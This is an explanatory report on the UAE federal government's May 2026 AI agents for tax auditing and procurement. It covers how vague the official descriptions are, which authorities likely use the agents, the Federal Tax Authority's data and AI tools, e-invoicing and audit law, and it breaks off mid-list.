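# AI agents for tax auditing and procurement in the UAE federal government

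## The May 2026 launch and what was announced

On 20 May 2026, the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched its first four AI agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, data and tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The launch is part of a national programme that aims to move half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years.

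Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's vice president and prime minister, announced the agents at a retreat at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. More than 400 ministers, federal leaders and media officials attended, according to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) has nearly the same text, dated 20 May. The agents were a small part of the day, which also included workshops, a graduation ceremony for an AI training course and speeches on how governments should reorganise themselves around AI.

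### Federal and emirate governments

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, including Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Each emirate has its own ruler and government, with departments that run local services. The May launch was at the federal level, where ministries and authorities (together, the federal entities) work for the whole country.

The federal and emirate levels of government are easy to confuse because the same people and offices turn up at both. Sheikh Mohammed is prime minister of the UAE and also ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's media office published the federal announcement. The emirates also have their own AI programmes. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) covers a scheme that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 Dubai government entities. In October 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement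 (2025) gave TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for local services, a function that handles licence renewals and utility payments in the background.

On the day of the federal launch, The National (2026) cited TAMM as part of the UAE's track record with AI in government. That is a fair point about the country, but TAMM is weak evidence about federal tax auditing or purchasing, which are different work done by different bodies.

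### What an AI agent does

Suppose an accounts office receives an emailed invoice for ten chairs, and a clerk has to check it against the original order before anyone pays.

Fixed-rule automation, which offices have used for decades, compares the total on the invoice with the total on the order. It passes the invoice if the totals match and shows a warning if they differ. It can't process the invoice when the supplier leaves out the order number or sends a photograph of a paper invoice, because nobody wrote a rule for those cases.

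If the clerk uploads the photograph, a chatbot can often read it and check whether the sums add up. The clerk still has to find the order, look up the delivery and write to the supplier.

Given the whole job and access to the mailbox and order records, an agent can search for the order under the supplier's name, find that only eight of the ten chairs arrived, calculate the correct total and draft an email asking for a new invoice. It chooses each step based on what it found in the previous one, so nobody has to lay out the sequence in advance.

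When the office sets up the agent, it decides whether the email then goes out automatically or waits for the clerk. It could let the agent send routine emails and hold back anything that involves money, or it could make the clerk approve every line. So the word "agent" does not specify how much the software may do without a person, which is what one most wants to know about a tax audit or a government contract.

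"Agentic AI" is the UAE government's name for AI systems that plan and carry out work as well as answer questions. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, told the retreat that these systems can complete chains of tasks as well as find information. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) quotes him comparing agentic AI to "an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign". Ibrahim (2026), in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed*, also distinguishes it from "chatbots and basic automation".

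الاتحاد's *حكومة الإمارات تعقد ورشة حول تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026), a report on a government workshop in June, uses an Arabic term for "Agentic AI" that literally means "assistant AI". This probably explains why Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) called the four systems assistants on launch day. Readers may think the same systems are less independent when they are called assistants in Arabic than when they are called agents in English.

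### The target of 50% in two years

The agents follow from a Cabinet decision of 23 April 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that the government aims to move 50% of its "sectors, services, and operations" to agentic AI within two years, or by about April 2028. Ministries and federal entities are to make the change in phases, and a taskforce under Al Gergawi leads the work.

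The government's wording of the 50 per cent target has changed. On 18 May, two days before the launch, the Cabinet spoke of "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations" and no longer mentioned "sectors", according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. In October the minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, said the goal was half of federal services within the next two years, as خليل (2026) reported in *عمر العلماء*. Taken literally, that moves the deadline to October 2028, though he may only have been loosely repeating the April promise.

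None of these versions includes a counting method. A ministry could count the services on its list, the transactions it handles or the hours its staff work, and half would mean something very different in each case. The Cabinet left part of this to teams inside each federal entity, which are to set targets and choose indicators. The government also has not said how much of a service an agent must handle before the whole service counts as moved to agentic AI, for example whether checking one form in a ten-step procedure would be enough.

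Sheikh Mohammed said in April that the government would assess ministers, directors general and entities on how well and how fast they adopt agentic AI. That gives every entity a reason to announce systems early, so "launched" may not mean that a system is fully in use. In June the government followed up with a 90-day sprint in which 50 federal entities were to develop agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*.

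The official account calls the four systems the nation's first cohort of AI agents, but Al Gergawi told the same retreat that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs already operated around 140 agentic AI assistants on GovAI, a government platform. The four may be the first that the government launched for the state as a whole, or the first for specialised work. The official account does not explain how they relate to the 140.

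### The wording on the two agents

The government gave each agent one sentence. The two that matter here come to 48 words between them.

According to the Dubai Media Office, the procurement agent supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing procedures by optimising workflows, with the aim of making operations faster and more efficient.

The procurement team still does the work in this sentence, which does not describe the agent choosing a supplier, awarding a contract or approving a payment. "Sourcing" usually means finding and comparing suppliers, an early stage of a purchase, but it can also mean buying in general. "Optimising workflows" could mean almost anything, from filling in forms to deciding which request a team handles first. The promised benefits are efficiency and speed, with no mention of lower prices, fairer competition or less fraud.

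The government described the tax auditing agent as "designed to enhance data verification and tax review processes" and said it is "significantly improving compliance, audit turnaround times, and the quality of final outcomes".

"Designed to" describes an intention. Data verification presumably means checking whether figures agree with one another or with other records. Tax review could mean anything from a first look at a return to a full audit, and "tax review processes" could cover an agent that ranks returns by risk or one that only adds up columns. The sentence does not mention the agent picking which taxpayers to audit, deciding how much tax someone owes or imposing a penalty, but it doesn't rule these out.

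The second half of the sentence is better read as a prediction, although it is worded like a result. The government made the claim on launch day and gave no figure to support "significantly", no comparison with audits done without the agent and no mention of a trial. The National's report that evening said the agent "is expected to improve compliance and audit speed".

The other two are a customer happiness agent, which gives service staff quick access to information, and a technical support agent, which "manages IT services" and helps technical teams fix faults.

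These modest descriptions contrast with the government's statements about the programme as a whole. In April Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, spoke of moving half the government to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* describes the planned models as capable of "making decisions independently".

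Both descriptions could be true if the programme aims at independent decisions but starts with products that only help staff, which would be easier and sensible. Alternatively, the sentences about the two agents may be short and promotional, and leave out powers that the agents have. The launch text doesn't settle this, but its description of the two agents as support is better evidence about them than a speech about AI in general.

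### What some outlets added

Several reports claimed more for the agents than the government did. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Deploys First AI Agents to Automate Key Government Services* said that the agents handle complex tasks "without direct human intervention". The official account of the launch contains no such statement. Sheikh Mohammed had used a similar phrase in April, four weeks before the launch, but he was describing AI models in general when he said that they can run a series of actions "without human intervention".

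MENA Startup Digest credits Middle East AI News as its source. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* kept close to the official sentences on each agent, but added the phrases "live operational deployment" and "autonomous AI execution". A note at the end discloses that the article was written and edited with the help of AI. The claim about human intervention is not in that article; MENA Startup Digest added it.

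Other additions are smaller. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support*, the agents are "deployed across departments", though the government named no department. On 29 May, The National (2026) mentioned in passing that officials had launched agents "to manage tax auditing, technical support and procurement". The government used "manage" only for IT services. It said the tax agent helps to verify data, which is a much narrower role than managing audits.

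None of these outlets cites a document or an official for the extra detail, so it is best treated as their own interpretation.

### What the government did not disclose

The retreat did produce some numbers about AI agents, only not about these. Sultan Al Jaber, the minister of industry and the head of the state oil company ADNOC, told the audience that the company runs more than 115 agents in functions that include procurement and auditing. Al Jaber added that 20,000 employees had learned to build AI models for their own jobs, that 3,000 of those models were active, and that use of agentic AI had reached 80% over the previous 90 days. These are figures about use, and they don't show whether the agents do the work well. But the government offered nothing even of this kind for its own four agents. Its launch text leaves out:

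- the AI models that the agents run on, and where those models run, which matters for confidential tax records and suppliers' bids;
- the supplier, if a company built the agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports on partners who joined the government's wider AI effort in November, but that was six months after the launch and does not show who built these two;
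- the data that each agent can read, and whether it can change records or only look at them;
- the volume of work, such as the number of tax returns or purchases that pass through an agent in a month;
- error rates, for instance how often the tax auditing agent raises a doubt about a correct return or misses a wrong one;
- the approval steps, meaning who checks an agent's output and at what point. A general rule came later: on 8 December the government announced a decree-law under which AI-generated decisions and recommendations need human review, as The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reported;
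- the federal entity that uses each agent, and the date on which its staff began to use it.

The last gap is the easiest to narrow. Only a few federal bodies could plausibly use a tax auditing agent, whereas almost every ministry has procurement staff.

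## Which authorities are responsible for the two agents

The government has not said which authority uses either agent. Its launch text, published by the Dubai Media Office, credits all four systems to "the UAE Government" and names no ministry or authority that runs them. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) credits only "the UAE". The most likely candidates are the Federal Tax Authority (FTA) and the Ministry of Finance. By early December 2026, no statement in English or Arabic had been found in which either confirmed that it owns or uses the agents.

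Different bodies could build an agent, run it, use it and be legally responsible for the result. Only the legal responsibility is fairly clear. The National reported that the December decree-law bars AI systems from taking over the roles or decision-making powers of government authorities. The FTA is therefore still legally responsible for a tax assessment (its formal decision on how much tax a person owes), whoever built the software, and a ministry that signs a contract is legally responsible for that contract. Who holds the other roles can only be inferred, and the inference is much stronger for tax than for procurement.

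### The tax auditing agent

The FTA administers, collects and audits federal taxes. UAE Legislation's *مرسوم اتحادي رقم (18) لسنة 2026 بتعيين مدير عام الهيئة الاتحادية للضرائب* (2026) made Abdulaziz Al Mulla its director-general from 16 February. The decree cites the authority's founding law of 2016. The FTA has audited value added tax (VAT) for years, and the newer corporate tax falls under the same procedural law, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *From VAT to Corporate Tax* (2025). The Ministry of Finance issues the detailed rules. Simmons & Simmons' *UAE updates tax procedures* (2026) describes amendments, in force since 1 April, that include new audit powers.

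FTA staff will almost certainly be the users of an agent that reviews taxpayers' returns, because it needs the FTA's records and needs FTA auditors to act on what it finds. The agent might instead help ministries check their own tax affairs, in which case any finance department could use it. This is less likely because the improvements promised in the launch text, to "compliance" and "audit turnaround times", sound much more like a tax authority's work.

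It is less clear who built the agent. The FTA could have built it itself, since the projects Sheikh Mohammed looked at during the retreat included some that federal ministries and entities had developed themselves. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs could equally have built it for the FTA on the GovAI platform.

The FTA's board had discussed AI three weeks earlier, on 30 April. The board's chairman, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is also the UAE's finance minister. According to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026), he directed the authority "to begin preparations to keep pace with" the 50% target that the Cabinet had set the week before. He spoke of AI "making highly accurate decisions with unprecedented speed" in financial management, while staff concentrate on planning, oversight and innovation.

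The account of the meeting is detailed but does not mention an AI agent for audits. It covers VAT refunds on citizens' new homes, electronic invoicing, the FTA's online platform EmaraTax and the digital stamps on tobacco. It lists 743,000 businesses and people registered for corporate tax, up from about 710,000 in the February report to the board on protocol.dubai.ae. The 936 "tax agents" it also lists are people licensed to represent taxpayers, not AI agents.

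An order to begin preparing is odd if the FTA was about to put a new audit system into use. The FTA may have had the agent ready but left the announcement to the prime minister. Another body may have built it, or the agent may still have been at an early stage on 20 May, with the launch closer to a presentation. The wording of the order fits the last two explanations a little better. But the order covered the whole 50% programme, and an authority can begin preparing for that while one project is already well advanced.

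Al Mulla, the director-general, has discussed the FTA's use of AI since the launch, but he has not settled whether the FTA is responsible for the tax auditing agent. In June he said that the authority uses AI to analyse data, assess risk and process requests, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE Federal Tax Authority Harnesses AI to Overhaul Tax Services*. Risk assessment is close to auditing, but the FTA has tools for it other than the agent. His August article on governance for the newspaper Al Bayan, *الإدارة الضريبية الحديثة* (2026), describes two systems that look for non-compliance and names the commercial product behind one of them, but it does not mention the tax auditing agent.

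That omission is mild evidence that the agent was not yet central to the FTA's work, because Al Mulla was writing about this kind of software less than three months after the launch. But tax authorities have good reason to say little about how they audit, since a taxpayer who knows what the software looks for can avoid it.

Aletihad's Arabic edition reported that the FTA held a hackathon in November on agentic AI for tax, aimed at making services more efficient and proactive. This confirms the authority's interest in agents, but the hackathon could have been about entirely new agents.

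### The procurement agent

The Ministry of Finance sets the federal procurement rules and runs the Digital Procurement Platform, the online system through which federal entities buy from suppliers. Each entity makes its own purchases, so procurement has no equivalent of the FTA. The people the agent "supports" could therefore work in one ministry, a few that are trying it out, or all of them.

The ministry could have built the agent into its platform, where every entity would encounter it. Alternatively, individual entities could run their own copies, or the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs could offer it to the others, perhaps through GovAI.

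The Cabinet's general policy favours a shared procurement agent over dozens of separate ones. In April it approved a guide for digital government projects that encourages entities to reuse what already exists and avoid duplication, according to the Dubai Media Office.

The finance ministry does not lead the effort to bring agentic AI into procurement, although it has the platform and so looks like the natural owner of a shared agent. On launch day Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, put procurement in a work track on government operations, together with human resources, finance and internal audit. Aletihad reports that Maryam Al Hammadi, a minister of state and the secretary general of the Cabinet, leads this track. So a Cabinet official may have sponsored the procurement agent, even if it works inside the finance ministry's system.

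The ministry's own announcements don't settle this either. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Holds Workshop on Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Procurements* (2024) is about how government bodies should choose and buy AI products, not about using AI to do the buying. The ministry's *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into call centre* (July 2026) reports that staff at its call centre, where it had introduced generative AI, resolved 97.11% of enquiries at first contact, against a target of 90%. The ministry is evidently willing to publish figures about its AI projects, but no similar announcement about the procurement agent has come to light.

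### The chain of command

The two agents are part of a programme that the centre of government directs, whichever body runs them. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and chairman of the Presidential Court, oversees the programme on behalf of the president. Under him, Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that leads the work.

Aletihad's reports mention two committees that may be the same body as that taskforce. Its report on the retreat calls Al Gergawi chairman of the Agentic AI Project Executive Committee. In August, a "National Committee for the Agentic AI Project" organised a workshop for more than 100 officials, according to Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026). Alternatively, the government may have added another layer of administration.

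Al Gergawi divided the work into five tracks. The most relevant here are the operations track and the technology and data track. Al Olama, the AI minister, leads the latter, which covers entities' procedures for adopting AI assistants, the list of approved systems and the infrastructure for running the models. The other three tracks cover staff training, strategy and public services. Tax auditing doesn't fit neatly into any of the five. The "internal audit" in the operations track means the government checking its own work rather than auditing taxpayers.

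The Dubai Media Office reported that, under the framework the Cabinet adopted on 18 May, the minister or head of each federal entity leads its project team, which includes the officials in charge of services, operations and digital technology. At the Ministry of Finance, that leader is Sheikh Maktoum. At the FTA, it is presumably Al Mulla, who works under a board that Sheikh Maktoum chairs. Sheikh Maktoum therefore oversees both of the most likely candidates and could clarify which entity uses which agent.

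In June the government created the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. Al Olama leads the authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Ata (2026), in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. It combines the government's AI office, its data office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator. Its duties include coordinating policy on agentic AI, managing government data platforms and setting rules for sharing data between public bodies. The authority did not exist when the two agents were launched, but it may now decide which records they can use from other parts of government.

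The government holds the people in this chain to account mainly for adoption. The assessments that Sheikh Mohammed announced in April cover how well and how fast they adopt agentic AI, their understanding of the technology, and their mastery of AI tools. The criteria do not include error rates or complaints from taxpayers or suppliers. The April framework does provide for "continuous performance and impact assessment" as the programme spreads, so somebody may be measuring quality. Still, a minister or director general will conclude from the criteria that slow adoption will count against them.

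Al Gergawi also said that the government would link AI training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews for its 80,000 federal employees.

This matters more for tax auditing than for technical support, where an agent's wrong diagnosis loses a technician an afternoon. If an audit team trusts a wrong result, a business may have to pay tax it doesn't owe and then fight to get it back, even though the team's minister or director general has met the adoption target.

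The pressure to show adoption makes the lack of later announcements more puzzling. The FTA and the ministry may report their progress privately to the taskforce and leave publicity to the prime minister's office, or there may not yet have been much to report.

### How use may have spread after May

More than one authority may now use each agent, even if only one did in May. Aletihad reported on 10 June, in *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026), that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs had opened the 90-day sprint with a workshop for more than 300 people. Each of the 50 participating entities had until about 8 September to choose, design and begin its own agentic AI service or operation.

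Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes three phases. An entity first selected a suitable service or operation, then designed how that service or operation would work with AI, and finally defined the technical requirements and drew up initial plans to implement it. Because the last phase ends with plans, an entity could apparently complete all three and still have no working agent, although the newsletter calls the process a full service launch within 90 days.

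Procurement and contracts, financial and administrative affairs, and internal audit were among the ten priority areas. Organisers told entities to favour work with many transactions, clear written procedures, up-to-date data and some existing automation. Routine purchasing fits that description well, so several entities may have picked it. Some may have adopted the May agent and others built their own, so there could now be several procurement agents.

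Tax auditing was not among the ten areas, which is unsurprising because the list covers functions that most ministries share and only the FTA audits federal taxes. If the FTA took part, it could have used its 90 days to extend the tax auditing agent or to work on something unrelated, such as refunds.

The government probably knows which authorities are responsible for the two May agents. The operations track began by surveying all ministries and federal entities and recording which AI applications they already had or were developing. That inventory should show who uses the agents, but no public version has been found. In September, Sheikh Mansour reviewed progress on agentic AI across the federal government, according to TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*.

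In the most recent change, the Cabinet approved the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem, or FedAI, on 25 November, as The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, describes it as a shared platform on which ministries and other federal entities can develop, adopt and operate agents without each having to assemble its own technology. The entities can also share what they build, so FedAI should make it cheaper for a ministry to adopt a procurement agent that already works well in another.

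Two days after the Cabinet's approval, the government announced the first 17 partners, a mix of national and international companies. Faisal lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE company Arabic.AI among them. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the partners will give government entities access to AI models, platforms and other products.

No available source places the two May agents on FedAI. The Cabinet approved FedAI six months after the agents launched, so they must have started on another platform, presumably GovAI. Moving them to FedAI later would make sense because the government wants entities to share systems, but nobody has announced a move. The government also has not explained whether FedAI replaces GovAI or runs alongside it.

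The move would matter because the data involved includes tax records and suppliers' bids. CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) reports that FedAI agents will run on infrastructure that the government controls. This should give the government more say over where the data goes, though it doesn't rule out using a foreign company's model. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on the same day aims to keep at least 90% of agentic AI systems on secure government infrastructure. Up to a tenth could therefore run elsewhere, and the government has not said whether systems that handle tax records could be among them.

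## The tax data and AI tools the Federal Tax Authority already had

If the FTA uses the tax auditing agent, as seems likely, the agent can check only what the FTA holds or can obtain. When the agent launched in May 2026, that was mainly tax returns and supporting documents from businesses. From January 2027, the FTA will also receive data from individual invoices on a large scale, so software will be able to check much more.

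### The three main federal taxes

VAT is a 5% tax on most sales of goods and services. A business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases and pays the FTA the difference. If a furniture maker sells a hotel ten chairs for AED 10,000 (about $2,700), it adds AED 500 of VAT. The maker owes the FTA that AED 500, less any VAT it paid on the wood, and the hotel can usually claim the AED 500 back. The sale therefore affects both businesses' tax returns, and a VAT auditor wants them to agree.

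The UAE introduced corporate tax, a tax on profit, in 2023. The rate is 0% on the first AED 375,000 and 9% above that, so a company with a profit of AED 500,000 pays AED 11,250. Excise tax applies to a short list of products, at rates from 50% to 100% in October 2025, according to Lexis Middle East's *UAE* (2025). Nukta's *UAE Federal Tax Authority expands AI services to automate refunds, simplify compliance* reports that sweetened drinks are now taxed by volume, in tiers based on their sugar and sweetener content.

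Besides its 743,000 corporate tax registrants, the FTA had 587,000 for VAT and 1,787 for excise tax in April 2026, according to maktoum.ae. The VAT figure was about 573,000 in the previous report to the board, according to Dubai Media Office's *Maktoum bin Mohamed reviews Federal Tax Authority's development plans*. Many businesses pay more than one tax, so the three numbers can't be added together. The number of returns helps explain why the FTA would want software to read some of them. If each VAT registrant files four times a year, VAT alone produces more than 2.3 million returns a year.

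### What EmaraTax holds

Businesses use EmaraTax to register, file returns, pay tax and ask for refunds. The platform also holds details such as a company's trade licence and address. The FTA is linking its systems to those of other bodies. Both board reports mention this work but don't name most of the bodies. These links could help an AI agent find, for example, a company that has a trade licence but never registered for tax.

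A VAT return gives only totals. The hotel's return shows how much VAT it charged and how much it is claiming back, but it doesn't list individual purchases such as the chairs. Software can use these totals to check the arithmetic and compare the claim with the hotel's earlier returns or with those of similar hotels. It can also compare the hotel's sales with the revenue it declared for corporate tax.

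These comparisons can show that a return is unusual, but rarely that it is wrong. A hotel that claims back twice its normal VAT may be cheating, or it may have refurnished every room. To find out, an auditor has to ask for the invoices.

### How an electronic invoice reaches the FTA

The UAE is introducing electronic invoicing, which will give the FTA invoice data without it having to request the data from businesses. An electronic invoice is a file in a fixed format that a computer can process directly. PDFs, Word documents, scans and emails don't count, according to the Ministry of Finance.

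Businesses send these invoices through accredited service providers, companies whose systems the government has tested. The government calls the arrangement a "five-corner model". The corners are the supplier, the supplier's provider, the buyer's provider, the buyer and the FTA. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Electronic Invoicing Guidelines* (2026) set out the steps, which would work like this for the chairs:

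1. The furniture maker sends the invoice data to its provider.
2. The maker's provider checks the data, converts it to the standard format if necessary and sends the invoice to the hotel's provider. At the same time, it reports the tax data to the FTA.
3. The hotel's provider checks the invoice, confirms receipt and passes it to the hotel. It also reports the tax data to the FTA. If the invoice fails the check, the provider notifies the FTA and the maker's provider instead.
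4. The FTA confirms to both providers that it has received their reports, and they pass the confirmations on to the maker and the hotel.

The FTA thus receives a report of the sale from each side. But both reports come from the same invoice, so the second shows only that a valid invoice reached the hotel's provider, not that the hotel received any chairs.

The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministerial Decision No. 243 of 2025 on the Electronic Invoicing System* (2025) generally requires the maker to issue the invoice within 14 days of the sale or the payment, whichever comes first. The provider reports to the FTA as it sends the invoice, so the FTA should know about the sale within about two weeks. The hotel files its VAT return only after its tax period ends.

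The UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Electronic Invoice Mandatory Fields* (2026) lists 51 fields that an electronic tax invoice must have. They include the names and tax numbers of the seller and buyer, the date and the totals. Each line also needs a description of the item, the quantity, the price, the tax rate and the VAT in dirhams.

The FTA may not receive all 51 fields automatically. The guidelines define "tax data" loosely, as information needed for tax reporting, such as registration numbers, transaction details and tax amounts. However, Decision No. 243 lets the FTA access and use any data in the system, so it could presumably obtain the rest.

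### When electronic invoicing becomes compulsory

As of early December 2026, these are the deadlines:

| Who | Appoint a provider by | Use electronic invoicing from |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with annual revenue of AED 50 million or more | 30 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Businesses with lower revenue | 31 March 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Government entities | 31 March 2027 | 1 October 2027 |

Most of the dates come from the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministerial Decision No. 244 of 2025* (2025). Large businesses originally had to appoint a provider by 31 July 2026, but the ministry's *Ministerial Decision No. (66) of 2026* (2026) gave them three more months and left their January start unchanged. Those that miss the deadlines face fines of AED 5,000 a month, according to Varghese's *UAE e-invoicing deadline*.

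The latest change found is the ministry's decision of 19 October, which keeps the 2027 dates but excludes transactions between members of the same tax group until the end of 2028 (Varghese, *UAE eases e-invoicing rules*). Businesses may also now store invoice data abroad if the FTA can get it on request.

Sales to consumers are outside the system until the finance minister decides otherwise. The FTA will therefore see what a supermarket buys from its wholesalers but not what it sells at the till. The rules also exclude many financial services and tickets for international flights.

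The tax auditing agent launched on 20 May 2026, too early to depend on electronic invoicing data. The Ministry of Finance had let businesses begin exchanging electronic invoices with one another in April, with reporting to the FTA due to follow before July, according to VATupdate's *UAE launches eInvoicing 4-Corner model, advancing digital transformation for businesses* (2026). The pilot of the full model, which adds the FTA as the fifth corner, began only in late June, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Finance Announces Pilot Phase of the Electronic Invoicing System* (2026). No business has to use the system yet, so the FTA has data only from those that joined the pilot or started voluntarily.

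### What invoice data lets a machine check

With invoice data, software can add up the VAT on every invoice that names the hotel as the buyer and compare the total with the hotel's claim. If the hotel claims AED 40,000 and the VAT on its invoices comes to AED 31,000, someone can ask about the AED 9,000 gap. This is much more useful than knowing only that the claim looks high for a hotel of that size.

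Software can also check whether the furniture maker is registered for VAT, whether its return is large enough to include the AED 500 and whether the hotel has claimed for the same invoice twice. It can compare the tax rate on each line with the description of the item.

Under the UAE Ministry of Finance's guidelines, the FTA is to analyse electronic invoices "for tax audits and fraud detection". The ministry also expects the e-invoicing system to fill in parts of VAT returns automatically, which should prevent some errors before filing.

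Most of this matching doesn't need an AI agent, because ordinary software can add up invoices and compare numbers by fixed rules. An agent would be more useful when the numbers don't match. It could look for a credit note that explains the AED 9,000, read the item descriptions or draft a question to the hotel. The government has not said whether the tax auditing agent does any of this.

Many gaps in the first half of 2027 will have innocent explanations. Large businesses will already be in the system, but many of their smaller suppliers won't have to join until July, so a large hotel will have valid paper or PDF invoices that the FTA can't see. An agent that treated every gap as suspicious would waste a lot of auditors' time and annoy many hotels.

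Some problems will remain even when everyone has joined. If two businesses agree to report a fake sale, their invoices will match. A cash sale without an invoice leaves nothing to match. Corporate tax also depends on wages, depreciation and other costs that don't appear on suppliers' invoices, so invoice data can confirm only part of a company's profit.

### AI tools that answer questions and prevent errors

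The FTA had several AI tools before the May launch. In October 2025, it showed five projects at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE's Federal Tax Authority Unveils Suite of AI Tax Solutions* (2025). Two of them answer questions.

FTAGPT is for FTA staff, mainly those in the call centre and others who deal directly with taxpayers. An employee types in a question about tax law, gets an immediate answer, and then decides what to tell the taxpayer. TARA, a virtual assistant on the FTA's website, answers the public directly, and no employee has to read its answers first. Taxpayers can ask it about procedures and legislation or check the status of an application. Lexis Middle East reports that the FTA had extended it to cover corporate tax returns and requests to reconsider fines.

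The FTA also uses AI to predict common filing errors, and sends taxpayers guidance based on those predictions. It has not said what data the system uses, though past returns and corrections would be the obvious choice. The stated purpose is to prevent errors, but a system that can predict them could also help to choose which returns to examine, so this use is closer to auditing than a chatbot is.

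Another GITEX project used machine learning to analyse data and "support tax compliance efforts". Of the five, this sounds most like a forerunner of the tax auditing agent, but the short description leaves out what data it used and who received the results. The remaining two projects were the automation of clarification requests, in which taxpayers ask how the law applies to them, and a proof of concept for the FTA's AI strategy.

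### Automated checks on refunds

The refund systems are more informative because they check documents and affect payments. UAE nationals who build a home can reclaim the VAT on its construction through the Maskan app. When a municipality issues the building's completion certificate or permit, the system creates a refund request and notifies the owner, who completes it online. AI then checks the refund amount and the suppliers' tax registration numbers, according to Nukta.

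These are smaller-scale versions of checks that a VAT auditor might make. The FTA had refunded about AED 3.72 billion under the scheme by the end of March 2026. AI automates only parts of the process. The FTA approves the applications, according to maktoum.ae, but it is not clear whether an employee looks at each one.

In October 2026 the FTA introduced a newer system for tourists, which it developed with Planet, the company that runs the tourist refund scheme. Tourists scan their face and photograph their passport and bank card in an app. At the airport, the platform matches their invoices with travel information, looks for unusual patterns and determines whether the rules require an inspection of the goods.

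Varghese's *UAE tourist VAT refunds cut to one business day* reports that tourists complete the claim in the app if no inspection is needed. Otherwise, a facial recognition gate sends them to a self-service kiosk for further verification. Refunds now take one business day, down from about nine.

So the FTA is willing to let software clear some claims, but the claims are small. The scheme has paid out about AED 4.2 billion over 25 million transactions since 2018, or roughly AED 170 each, so a mistake on one claim costs little. Because a wrong result in a business's tax audit could cost far more, the tourist platform is weak evidence that the FTA would give the tax auditing agent similar autonomy.

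### How the FTA adopts AI

The FTA says it generally starts introducing AI by looking at international practice and asking its own business units where AI could help, then assesses whether the data is ready. It then moves in phases from a proof of concept, a limited trial to see whether an idea works, to full operation. Nukta, which relays this account from the state news agency WAM, doesn't place the tax auditing agent at any of these stages.

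Risk assessment, one of the uses of AI that Al Mulla mentioned in June, usually means estimating which taxpayers or returns are most likely to be wrong, so that staff can check those first. In its description, the FTA does not specify what its AI assesses or how much weight staff give the result.

No source shows that the tax auditing agent is built on any of these tools. The checks on home-building refunds are perhaps the closest match to the "data verification" in the launch text, and reusing them would be sensible. But a team could also have built the agent separately on GovAI and given it access to EmaraTax, in which case it may share only data with the older tools.

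## How a federal tax audit works and where the agent fits

Under the UAE's Tax Procedures Law, a tax audit is an inspection of a person's or company's records, data or goods to determine whether they have met their tax obligations. The legal procedure has the same steps whichever tools the auditor uses.

*Federal Decree-Law No. 28 of 2022* (2022), in the translation published by the UAE Ministry of Finance, defines a tax auditor as "any employee of the Authority appointed to conduct a Tax Audit". Software can't be an employee, so the tax auditing agent can't be the auditor. This gives taxpayers only limited protection, because most audit powers belong to "the Authority", meaning the FTA as a whole, and the law rarely names the official who must use them. An auditor could sign findings that software had largely produced. The December decree-law partly closes this gap by banning AI systems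 from taking over an authority's powers.

### The law in force and its time limits

The law took effect in March 2023, and the government amended it in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 amendments, in force since 1 January 2026, deal mainly with refunds, time limits, the correction of errors and a new power for the FTA to issue binding directives, according to the law firm Hadef & Partners.

An executive regulation sets the detailed rules. PwC's *Amendments to the Executive Regulations of the Tax Procedures Law* (2026) lists the articles that changed on 1 April 2026, which cover record keeping, disclosure of errors, seized documents, refunds and information sharing with other government bodies. Neither firm mentions a change to the notice period, audit results or appeals, so the earlier rules on those should still apply.

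The FTA generally has five years from the end of a tax period to audit it or to assess the tax. It has longer in these cases:

- If it notifies the taxpayer of an audit before the five years run out, it has four years from that notice to finish.
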